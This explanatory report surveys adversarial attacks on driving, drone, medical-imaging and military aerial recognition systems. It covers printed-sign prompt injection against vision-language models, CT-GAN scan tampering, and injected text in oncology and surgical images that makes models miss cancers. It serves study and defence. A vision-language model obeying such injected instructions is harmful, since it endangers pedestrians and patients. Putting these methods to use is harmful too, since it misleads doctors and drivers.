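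In the first stage of the search, a second language model proposes short phrases, learns which ones worked, and proposes more. In the second stage, an optimisation program tries combinations of these phrases and colours, and concentrates on the most successful ones. Colour sometimes affected the outcome as well as wording. In one example, a driving model ignored a sign and stopped for pedestrians, but obeyed a sign with the same word in different colours.

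The attack was tested on three tasks. In the driving task, the DriveLM system answers a chain of questions about a street scene and chooses an action. In the landing task, a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, the CloudTrack system looks for a police car from the air, and the attacker labels an ordinary car as one.

The best-known success rates, reported in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, are 81.8% for driving, 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking. These figures are still in the paper's introduction, but the revised paper's main results for OpenAI's GPT-4o are 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking, with the driving rate unchanged. The older landing figure also came from GPT-4o, and the older tracking figure apparently did too.

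All these percentages come from signs that the researchers inserted digitally, into street photographs for driving and into simulated scenes for the drones. They tested the finished signs on pictures they had not used in the search, which is a fairer test. They also printed signs and filmed them with a robotic vehicle's camera. Anybody can download and run the second model in the table, InternVL2.5 8B.

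| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with the sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, new photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing, new simulated scenes | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking, new simulated scenes | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic vehicle, printed sign on another vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
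| Robotic vehicle, printed sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without an attack show how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer by itself. In the driving test, InternVL gave that answer for a third of the pictures. The sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better.

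The strongest results came from GPT-4o, which the researchers reached over the internet, so they concern a model in a data centre, not on an edge device. InternVL ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The "8B" in its name probably means 8 billion parameters, which would take up about 8 GB even at 8 bits each. The small detectors in most edge devices don't follow written instructions, so this attack doesn't apply to them.

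GPT-4o's explanations show how the attack works. In the robotic vehicle test, its answer mentioned an obstacle and the risk of a collision, but concluded that the sign made it safe to go on. The model had detected the danger but gave the sign more weight. In the landing task, it chose the hazardous roof because a sign called that roof safe and the other roof had no sign. The answer mentioned no hazard on the chosen roof, so it doesn't show whether the model had detected the danger.

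The sign still worked when conditions changed. In examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by understand. With simulated rain, GPT-4o still gave the attacker's answer in 72% of landing scenes and 80% of tracking scenes. A sign designed for one view did better on that view, at 84%, but fell to 48% on new ones. In a flight simulator where the drone's view changed as it moved, the attack sent the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs, whereas without the sign it always chose the safer roof.

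Ordinary adversarial patches did much worse on the landing task. The researchers computed them for a third model, LLaVA, with full access to its parameters. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers didn't report results for their text signs on LLaVA, so this comparison also reflects differences between the models.

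Burbano and colleagues used just over a hundred pictures and two general-purpose models, neither recent nor trained specifically for driving. They tested a robotic vehicle driving along a hallway, not a vehicle in public use, and scored the commands the model issued for individual camera frames.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, showed pictures of text to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude, in twelve font sizes and with ten kinds of distortion. They used embedding models, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, to measure the distance between each picture and the words in it. The smaller this distance, the more often the attack succeeded, with correlations between -0.71 and -0.93. Success also depended on whether the model could read the words and whether its safety training made it refuse. The study did not involve vehicles, but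 it suggests that newer models could be easier to mislead if they read better, or harder if their safety training is better.

Physical tests are still uncommon. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies the same problem in smart glasses, notes that most research uses digital images and that only limited work covers text in real surroundings. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) covers driving, but it studies patches instead of written commands.

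Burbano and colleagues argue that a vehicle must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. It cannot ignore all written text, because road workers hold up signs that it has to obey. They also reject a system that accepts instructions only from approved people, because a car regularly meets strangers with legitimate instructions, though such a system might work for a smart speaker in a home.

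### From a wrong answer to a collision

When a speed-limit sign is hidden, a car with driver assistance usually keeps showing the old limit on its dashboard. This has no effect if the driver has read the real sign, but if the driver relies on the display, the car may enter a 25 mph zone at 40 mph. In the United States, such zones are often residential streets or areas around schools. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the car would need about two and a half times as much road to brake to a stop as it would at 25 mph.

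The driver is a useful check because people and networks make different mistakes. Stickers that mislead a classifier usually leave the word "stop" readable to a person. But the check works only when the driver is looking at the road, and a driver who trusts the display may look less often. The infrared attacks described earlier are harder to notice because the sign looks normal to the driver.

Some cars respond to signs automatically, which leaves the driver less time to correct an error. A false stop sign could make such a car brake for no visible reason. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, 15 metres apart, and both can brake at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes suddenly and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car hits the first at about 18 mph. Missing a real stop sign on an empty road might have been safer for the front car's occupants.

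Lane keeping gives a driver even less time. The software finds the lane markings in each frame and steers continuously, so an error acts directly on the wheels. Burbano and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which patterns resembling dirt on the road misled such a system. In a rough calculation, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the system steers it three degrees off course at 30 mph, the car starts to cross the line after about 1.2 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel may correct this in time, but one who is looking away probably won't.

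In a driverless car, no occupant is responsible for noticing the mistake, so the car has to detect it from other sources of information. Maps are the most useful source for signs. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when its camera misses the sign. A map helps less against a false sign, because roadworks and accidents bring real temporary signs that no map contains. The car would be easy to fool if it obeyed every unmapped sign, but it can't ignore them all because it would then drive through roadworks at full speed. Maps and sign memory therefore both make adding a false sign more promising for an attacker than hiding a real one.

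Wang and colleagues' results don't show how useful maps are, since no map included the temporary signs on their car-park roof. They also checked the websites and manuals of the 13 brands with sign recognition. For 12, including all the brands they tested, they found no evidence that the car combines the camera's reading with another source. Makers don't publish everything about their systems, but a buyer should not assume that the car checks the camera's reading this way.

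Lidar and radar help more with obstacles than with signs. They can measure where a board is, and perhaps its shape, but they generally can't read what is printed on it. If an attacker puts up a poster of a false stop sign, lidar would correctly detect a flat object beside the road. These sensors can, however, detect a pedestrian on a crossing without the camera. A car with a separate emergency braking system could therefore override a command to drive on, whether the command came from a misread sign or from a vision-language model. The success rates in CHAI are based on the model's commands, so they don't show how often such a system would have prevented a collision.

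Even an uncorrected mistake doesn't always cause harm. A car that runs a stop sign hits something only if another road user is in the way and neither side reacts in time. The chance of harm for each passing car is:

chance that the wrong reading lasts × chance that nothing corrects it × chance that someone is in the way × chance that neither side avoids the collision.

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first is 50% and the others are 10% each. One passing car then has a 0.05% chance of a collision, or one in 2,000. If 1,000 vulnerable cars pass the sign every day, there will be a collision about every two days on average. The risk at the junction can therefore be serious even when the risk to each driver is small, because the sign stays in place and affects every vulnerable car.

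The studies of attacks on signs measure only the first factor. The others depend on the junction, the traffic, the driver and the rest of the car. Even a sound test on a cropped picture of a sign may reveal very little about how many crashes an attack would cause.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

Eykholt, Wang, Burbano and their colleagues all describe attacks that researchers staged. None of them points to a confirmed malicious attack on the image recognition of a vehicle in traffic. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful one could easily look like an ordinary error. A driver who misses a stop sign may never learn that the car also failed to recognise it, and council workers who remove stickers from a sign have no reason to suspect more than vandalism.

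Recognition systems also fail without an attacker. Burbano and colleagues cite a 2025 report of a driverless Waymo taxi that was confused by the hand signals of a construction worker who was trying to help. In the driving test, a third of InternVL's answers were already the errors the attacker wanted before the researchers had added a sign. Such failures show that a system is unreliable in certain scenes, and an attacker might learn from them, but they are not evidence of an attack.

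Real graffiti falls in between. People who draw on road signs mean to vandalise them, not to mislead vehicles, but some of their marks may happen to confuse a network. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like graffiti because people are used to it and tend to ignore it.

Researchers separate the two causes by repeating each test with an unaltered sign. Eykholt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. After a crash, an investigator could similarly drive the same model of car past the sign before and after cleaning it. But a change in the car's reading would show only that the marks had caused the error. To show intent, the investigator would need other evidence, such as the pattern's design files or the same unusual pattern on several signs. The investigator would also have to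 act quickly, before somebody cleans the sign or an update changes the car's software.

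## From an altered medical image to a wrong diagnosis

Someone who alters a medical image may mislead the doctor as well as the recognition model, because the image is often the main evidence for a treatment. Unlike a driver, who can check the dashboard display by looking at the road, a doctor cannot check a scan by looking directly at the patient's lungs. Medical images are also files that pass through many computers, so an attacker can alter them digitally and avoid most of the problems with printing, lighting and distance that an attack through a camera faces.

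### From the scanner to the clinician

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes how a CT scan usually moves through a hospital. The scanner takes X-ray images of the body slice by slice, and these together form a three-dimensional scan. The computer that controls the scanner, typically a Windows PC, sends the scan in the standard DICOM file format to a central server, the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, opens the file on another computer and writes a report for the doctor treating the patient.

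An attacker who reaches the central server, or the cable between it and the scanner, can alter every scan that passes through, while one who infects a single radiologist's computer can alter only the scans opened there. The office PC that handles appointments often has both email and access to the image network, so it may give an attacker a way in. In 2019, a quick search by Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. Some images arrive on disc from outside clinics, so somebody could alter them before the hospital's own security applies.

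Endoscopes, retinal cameras and portable ultrasound probes also produce files or video, but the recognition may happen earlier. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes software for general-purpose computers from software sold bundled with the maker's own hardware. GI Genius, a module for finding lesions in endoscope video, belongs to the bundled group. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,016 medical devices that use machine learning, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Radiology software can work on finished files, so it need not run inside the scanner. On-device recognition makes more sense for equipment that has to respond during an examination or work without a reliable connection, such as an endoscopy module or a portable microscope.

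Physically changing the scene is rarely practical in medical imaging, because an attacker can't put a printed patch on a lung, and staff control the patient's position and how the image is taken. But an attacker who can edit the image file controls every pixel exactly, so tests that alter images digitally are fairly realistic for a hospital network.

Exceptions include skin photographs and microscope slides, which show something an attacker could touch, and retinal cameras, where a doctor could attach a patch to the lens.

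### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in *Science* by Samuel Finlayson of Harvard Medical School and others, points to the competing interests within health care and the billions of dollars that depend on the outputs of its systems. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), puts American health spending at about $3.3 trillion in 2016 and cites an estimate that fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011.

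One scenario builds on the real case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. In the scenario, an insurer responds to such cases by paying only when its own model confirms from a photograph that surgery is needed. The dermatologist takes the photograph and could make a faint change to it before sending it. Sending a picture of somebody else's melanoma would be riskier, because medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints and the insurer could compare the picture with earlier ones. A faint change leaves the patient's distinctive features intact. If the dermatologist alters only borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, a human reviewer would find it hard to prove anything.

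Insurers and drug companies also have motives to alter images. An insurer could hide mild eye disease to pay for fewer operations, and a company running a drug trial could make tumours appear smaller. Finlayson and colleagues cite median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. All these schemes depend on insurers or regulators accepting a model's answer as proof, which was a forecast in 2018.

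Adversarial examples suit insurance fraud because the fraudster already has the image but has no access to the insurer's model. An intruder who controls the device running the model has less use for them, since replacing the model's output would be simpler.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an extortionist could alter a few of a hospital's scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. If a radiologist needed ten minutes per scan, as in their experiment, rereading 10,000 recent scans would take nearly 1,700 hours, and radiologists might still miss the altered ones.

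Someone who wants to harm a particular patient could alter a scan to add signs of disease or remove them. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a political candidate who withdraws from an election after a false cancer diagnosis. A biopsy might later expose the fraud, but by then the fright and the follow-up appointments could have achieved what the attacker wanted. Hiding a real cancer is probably more dangerous, because a patient with a clear scan has no reason to return until symptoms appear.

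### Changes that mislead only the model

Finlayson and colleagues built and tested three classifiers modelled on well-known medical systems. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up skin photographs. The table gives the share of pictures each classified correctly. In the transferred attacks, the stand-in model had the same design as the target but was trained separately.

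| Pictures given to the classifier | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change (PGD), white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change (PGD), transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical picture | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

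Each classifier chose between two answers, so a score near zero means the attacker reversed almost every diagnosis. The last row shows that covering part of the image causes little of the drop in score. A patch is easy to see, however, so it would work only where nobody looks at the image. The transferred attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the target's design, which may not be true in practice. Finlayson and colleagues think medical attackers often will know it, because many developers adapt the same few public networks and publish what they used.

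Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, studied image recognition for an edge device, a mobile microscope that checks blood cells for malaria. They quantised a research model to 8 bits, which reduced it to about 28 MB and left its accuracy at 97.9%. The model withstood a one-step attack, but a white-box PGD attack cut its accuracy to 0%. An attack transferred from a stand-in model left accuracy at 81.0%. These results fit the earlier evidence that 8-bit storage is no defence and that a transferred attack's success depends heavily on the stand-in.

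The white-box result assumes that an attacker can alter the picture between the microscope's camera and its model. This assumption is more realistic if the microscope sends its pictures to a separate phone or computer for analysis.

Hasan and colleagues also cite a lung-scan model whose accuracy fell from 98.9% to 4.0% under a PGD attack. Other researchers have changed diagnoses by altering a single pixel, but Morshed and colleagues found that studies of such attacks often rely on narrow data sets and inconsistent measures.

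### Tumours added to and removed from scans

Mirsky and colleagues instead changed what the scan appears to show. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates false images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the false images increasingly convincing.

The program CT-GAN cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, blanks the centre and fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version, trained on cancerous growths, fills the gap with a tumour. Another, trained on tiny harmless nodules, replaces a tumour with something that looks benign. The program then adds noise to hide the blur left by processing and puts the cube back. It needs no human artist, so it could run as malware on a hospital network with no internet connection.

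Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 complete scans without knowing that some were altered. Thirty scans had tumours added, thirty had real tumours removed, and twenty were genuine. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy, though the study's detailed results put the second figure at 90% (81 of 90 readings). They made one mistake in 60 readings of the genuine scans, so poor skill doesn't explain the errors. They said a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

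Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The added tumours still misled them 60% of the time and the removals 87% of the time. These percentages are rough because they correspond to 9 and 13 of only 15 readings, with three radiologists each reading five scans of each kind. The difference is still plausible, because a suspicious radiologist can examine an added tumour, while a removed one leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. The radiologists also mistook some genuine findings for fakes and had little confidence in their answers.

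A lung-cancer model that had won a $1 million competition did no better. Mirsky and colleagues say that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan they altered, but their detailed results show that it still reported cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed from the scans. CT-GAN could fool the model without access to its gradients because the altered scans contained convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

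The researchers also tested whether a simpler program would be enough. They pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans and asked one radiologist, who knew about the tampering, to separate them from ten genuine cancer scans. The radiologist caught all ten fakes but also mistook three genuine scans for fakes. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with CT-GAN's near-perfect success against readers who suspected nothing. It is fairer to compare it with CT-GAN's 60% success rate against warned readers, which is still much better than the simpler program's result.

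The researchers tested whether an attacker could reach the scans at a working hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until cleaning staff opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small hidden device between a CT scanner and the network. When they scanned a medical dummy, the hospital's system sent the file across the network twice, both times in readable form, although one connection was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes they also had the passwords of more than 27 staff members. The software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because it was not common practice.

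This second test exposed a weakness in products hospitals were using, whereas the reading test used scans from a public research collection. No radiologist in the study diagnosed a real patient from a scan altered on the hospital's network. Each test is convincing on its own, but a complete attack would also have to target the right patient at the right moment, using malware that stays hidden.

Mirsky and colleagues reported the flaws to the hospital and the supplier and published their code and altered scans. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compared programs for detecting such tampering, and *Jekyll* (2021) explored how generated disease images could be used for medical fraud. A more direct remedy is for the scanner to sign each file digitally, so that any later change invalidates the signature. DICOM already allows this, but Mirsky and colleagues had never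 seen a hospital use it. A signature can't reveal a patch on the lens or a change made before signing.

### Written instructions hidden in medical images

Some hospitals may use vision-language models to describe images or draft reports. Such a model may follow instructions written in an image, as with the road signs in CHAI. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks on four models from 2024, they told the model to report healthy tissue, placing the instruction in the written request, the image itself or the image before it.

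| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, these general-purpose models missed too many cancers for a hospital to rely on them. All 18 patients had cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. The attack still caused a large increase in missed cancers, and it requires no knowledge of the model's parameters. Tiny or low-contrast text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3.5, low contrast reduced the share of missed cancers from 58% to 33%.

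Clusmann and colleagues tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first answer. Neither measure protected Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5, the ethical instructions cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 28%.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to video. It used 100 clips from operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as finding polyps, noticing bleeding and spotting a sponge left in the body. False text that stayed on screen throughout a clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of four models, from 80% to 50%, and that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text shown only briefly lowered accuracy less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 71% when the text appeared only near the start.

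The false text could also make a model report bleeding that was not there. On ten clips without bleeding, text claiming that there was bleeding reduced the accuracy of another model, Qwen 2.5-VL, from 70% to 3%. On clips with real bleeding, GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy was 50% whether the text denying it was conspicuous or styled like ordinary device information. Staff are used to seeing text on an endoscopy screen and might not notice an extra line. With only ten clips per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain.

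Asking the models to reason step by step was not a dependable defence. It raised Qwen's accuracy on attacked bleeding clips from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

Zhang and colleagues added the text themselves, without breaking into an operating theatre. They think an attacker would most likely get in through the connection between the endoscopy unit and the model, particularly if the model runs in a data centre. Mitra and colleagues' best guess is that GI Genius uses a conventional image network, which would not follow written instructions.

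### Why average accuracy conceals an attack

A hospital may not notice an attack through a drop in its model's performance. For example, suppose 500 patients have a disease and a test finds 450 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 450/500 = 90%.

An attacker now hides the disease in 1% of these patients, or five people chosen at random. The test would have found 90% of them anyway, so the attack costs 4.5 detections on average:

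(450 − 4.5) / 500 = 89.1%.

Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to zero for the five patients, but by less than one percentage point for the hospital as a whole. Chance alone would usually move the result for a group this size by up to about 2.6 points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 89.1%, the hospital would need to compare about 18,000 diseased patients from before the attack with another 18,000 from afterwards. An attack on one chosen patient would be even harder to detect this way.

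The calculation also assumes that the hospital eventually learns who was ill. If it instead compares the model with a radiologist's reading of the same altered scans, it counts the five patients as healthy. The model then appears to find 445.5 of 495 diseased patients on average, which is exactly 90%, so the statistics don't reveal the attack.

A biopsy, a blood test or an earlier scan stored elsewhere would provide an independent check of the image. Hospitals usually order further tests after a positive result, so they are more likely to discover that a disease was added to an image than that one was hidden.

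### Whether a clinician would catch the error

Diagnostic software often only advises a clinician, and Clusmann and colleagues recommend that experts double-check critical decisions. How much human review helps depends on what the attacker changed.

A faint adversarial change leaves the disease visible to a person, so a clinician who examines the image before seeing the model's answer may still reach the right diagnosis. But people sometimes trust a machine over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose 100 patients have a disease that a clinician working alone would find in 90 of them, and the model wrongly clears all 100. If the clinician accepts half of the model's answers without examining the images properly, only 45 patients get the right diagnosis.

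It is much less certain how often clinicians would do this under attack. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* examined how a diagnostic model responded to adversarial images, but left the images' effect on radiologists' diagnoses to later work. The reading test by Mirsky and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because their radiologists read altered scans without advice from a model.

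That test does show that review offers little protection when the image itself contains false evidence. A clinician and a model looking at the same altered file aren't independent checks on each other. Before the warning, only one of the three radiologists mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been. As a possible explanation, Mirsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists searching for one thing overlooked something else that was obvious.

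Sometimes no clinician checks the result. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician's input. Hasan and colleagues point out that portable malaria microscopes are attractive because trained microscopists are scarce. The same shortage may leave nobody to review the result. Human review is therefore likely to be weakest in some of the places where on-device recognition is most useful.

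### What incident reports can reveal

Mirsky, Clusmann, Zhang and their colleagues all staged their attacks as research, and none of them cites a confirmed malicious attack on a diagnostic model in use. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) wrote that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact in the real world. Criminals do break into hospital computer systems, but using ransomware to lock or steal patient records is different from altering a scan.

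Official incident data can't fill the gap. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports to the FDA between 2015 and 2024 about devices with machine learning. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8%, roughly 114 reports, described injuries. The most common specific problem was poor image quality (421 reports), and 103 reports concerned false negatives, in which the device missed something.

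Manufacturers, hospitals and volunteers write these reports in their own words, and the researchers stress that finding a root cause takes a separate investigation. A missed tumour would be recorded as a false negative whether the cause was an attacker, a blurred scan or a weak model. The reports also don't include how many times people used the devices without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

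Ordinary software faults can look like tampering. A recall of 828 Incisive CT scanners involved faults that could cause misleading marks or wrong orientation labels in images, which could lead to a misdiagnosis. Some recalls do involve security weaknesses. One covered more than 64,000 insulin pumps because a stranger nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the dose, but such a weakness isn't evidence that anyone exploited it.

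Mitra and colleagues also examined 15 authorised devices and judged that attackers could feed false data to 11 of them, mostly through flaws in connected equipment. They based this judgement on published vulnerabilities and did not attack the devices.

Investigators would have better evidence if scanners and cameras kept a record of each original image. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the device store a hash, a short code calculated from the file, when it captures the image. If the file no longer matches its hash after a missed diagnosis, something changed the file. If it still matches, the cause was either an ordinary error or interference before the device recorded the image.

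## Deceiving military and security drones and aerial surveillance

An army has to assume that its opponent is trying to mislead its cameras. Soldiers hid vehicles and built dummy ones long before drones carried neural networks. It is unclear whether patterns calculated to fool these networks offer any advantage over nets, paint and plywood, because published tests have produced conflicting results and most were small.

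### What a drone recognises, and what a mistake costs

On a surveillance drone, a detector searches the video for people or vehicles and marks them for an operator. The drone can then send a few marked frames instead of continuous video, and one operator can watch a larger area. The objects often appear tiny in the video. In the simulated footage in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), a typical vehicle covered about 5,500 pixels from 20 metres up but about 700 from 60 metres.

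For target tracking, an operator selects one person or vehicle, and a different kind of network finds that target in each new frame. The flight software then steers the drone to follow it. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) lists surveillance, border control and police work among the uses of this tracking, but also stalking and attacks with explosives.

Terminal guidance covers the last part of an attack drone's flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, so the operator locks on to an object while the link still works and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. The tracker only has to find that object again, not classify it. A more autonomous weapon would also select its target by class, so it could hit a tractor that it misclassified as a tank. States disagree about how much human control the law should require.

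The harm depends on the kind of mistake. A surveillance drone that misses a parked lorry may find it on the next pass, but a lorry full of explosives may reach a checkpoint before then. A false target can waste a munition or distract an operator from a real one. If a weapon attacks a civilian it has mistaken for a fighter, the harm is irreversible.

Even without an attacker, false detections of civilian vehicles can outnumber correct detections of military ones. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. Its detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of the others as military. It then marks 9 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so roughly two-thirds of its detections are wrong. An operator who fears that an attacker is hiding vehicles may lower the detector's confidence threshold to catch more of them. This also makes the detector mark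 more civilian vehicles, which could endanger bystanders even if the attack hides nothing.

### Printed patterns on real cars

The best outdoor evidence that printed patterns can fool a detector from above comes from Australia. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested such patterns on three cars. They used a white-box attack against YOLOv3, a detector they had trained on overhead pictures of cars. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

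YOLOv3 gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an object. The printed patterns lowered the cars' average scores by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the layout. A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss a car whose score halved from 0.9 to 0.45, but would still report it if the score fell by a quarter, to 0.68.

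Du and colleagues compared cars carrying the printed patterns with bare cars, so the drop in score includes the effect of covering part of the car. They also tested random patterns in image files, which lowered the score by 22% to 29% on the street and by 51% in the car park. The printed patterns lowered it by 57% to 80% in seven of the eight outdoor results from the street, which covering alone probably doesn't explain. In the car park, however, the score for two of the three cars fell by only 25% and 49%, no more than with a random pattern in the image files.

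The attack was also easier because the researchers computed each pattern from photographs of the place where they later tested it. Hiding a vehicle that moves around would require a pattern that works against unfamiliar backgrounds.

Woo and Lee (2026) report in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that printed patterns reduced YOLOv3's confidence, but they describe the same outdoor experiment as Du and colleagues, so their paper adds no new outdoor evidence. All eleven outdoor values match, the numbers of video frames add up to the same totals, and the caption above the values cites the earlier paper.

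Woo and Lee's tests on image files are still useful because they compare calculated patterns with random ones. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was 56.2% on clean pictures. Calculated patterns reduced it to 6.0–10.9%, depending on the layout, and random patterns reduced it to 20.0–39.7%. Simply covering parts of the scene therefore accounts for 37–72% of the loss caused by the calculated patterns.

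In all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons, the detector's accuracy fell further with patterns computed using simulated rain, fog and snow than with patterns computed without them. Woo and Lee still say the simulation doesn't make a pattern more effective, because they judge by the detector's confidence, which fell less with these patterns. Accuracy should matter more than average confidence to a commander who wants to know whether a drone will find a lorry.

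### A desert test in which nothing worked

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found no frame in 22 drone videos in which a printed patch worked as intended. The videos showed a Jeep driving around a property in the California desert, filmed mostly from about 120 metres up. The researchers made the patches using four versions of the object detector Faster R-CNN and ran all four on the footage.

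The same patches had worked when added digitally to images. On aerial photographs of cars, one patch cut a detector's average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size cut it only to 0.27. Patches pasted into the desert pictures also worked, so the unfamiliar scenery doesn't explain the failure. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false detections, which suggests printing hadn't made them ineffective either.

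Scale is a more likely cause. For one of the detectors, the printed patch was about one-fortieth as wide as the ground that the digital patch covered in the satellite images used to compute it. In a separate digital test, shrinking either a patch or the image around it by about a tenth removed the effect. Hartnett and colleagues included random size changes when computing only one of their patches. Du and colleagues matched all their patterns to their real size in the scene and varied their size, angle and brightness when computing them.

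The failed test therefore provides less evidence about the best available attack than the paper's conclusion implies. The paper concludes that physical patches were "entirely ineffective" and that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with current methods. But a patch that stops working when it shrinks by a tenth was unlikely to work during a flight at changing heights. The test does show what may happen when an attacker uses a published method and ordinary training data to make a patch, then prints it without fitting it to the scene.

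Two of the detectors also performed poorly on clean overhead pictures, with one scoring almost zero and the other only 0.05. If a detector rarely finds vehicles, a test can't show whether a patch would have hidden them. Hartnett and colleagues deliberately chose models that a user with modest resources might deploy, but did not test small edge models.

### What 21 failures can rule out

Shrestha and colleagues tried to determine how much printing weakens an attacker's pattern. They measured the colours that one printer could produce and computed patterns using only those. The printable colours were about 46% less vivid than the set designers usually assume. Using only these colours strengthened the attack against three of six segmentation networks, which label every pixel in a picture, although the restriction should have weakened it. The attack became weaker against two of four detectors.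 The researchers tested whether having fewer colours or duller ones could explain the stronger attacks, and found support for neither explanation.

In a simulated city, each calculated decal was compared with an ordinary decal of the same size. For one segmentation network, the calculated decal raised the failure rate by 60 percentage points more than the ordinary one did. The four detectors were much harder to fool. Calculated decals made them miss 3% to 7% of the vehicles they would normally have found, and ordinary decals made them miss 1% to 5%. The calculated decals' advantage was at most 2.6 percentage points on any detector, including YOLOv8n, a network small enough for many edge devices.

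The decal worked best when viewed from low heights and nearly overhead. Against a segmentation network whose parameters the attacker knew, it succeeded 69% of the time in near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres, but 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% when the camera pointed almost straight down to zero when it viewed the scene from more than 60 degrees to the side.

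An attacker rarely knows in advance where a drone will look from, and this can make an attack much less effective. In a test on 24 simulated frames, a printable pattern computed separately for each frame made the network lose the vehicle every time, while a single pattern meant for all vehicles and views succeeded in 42% of them. Pictures of a successful attack on one scene can therefore be misleading about how well the attack would work in use.

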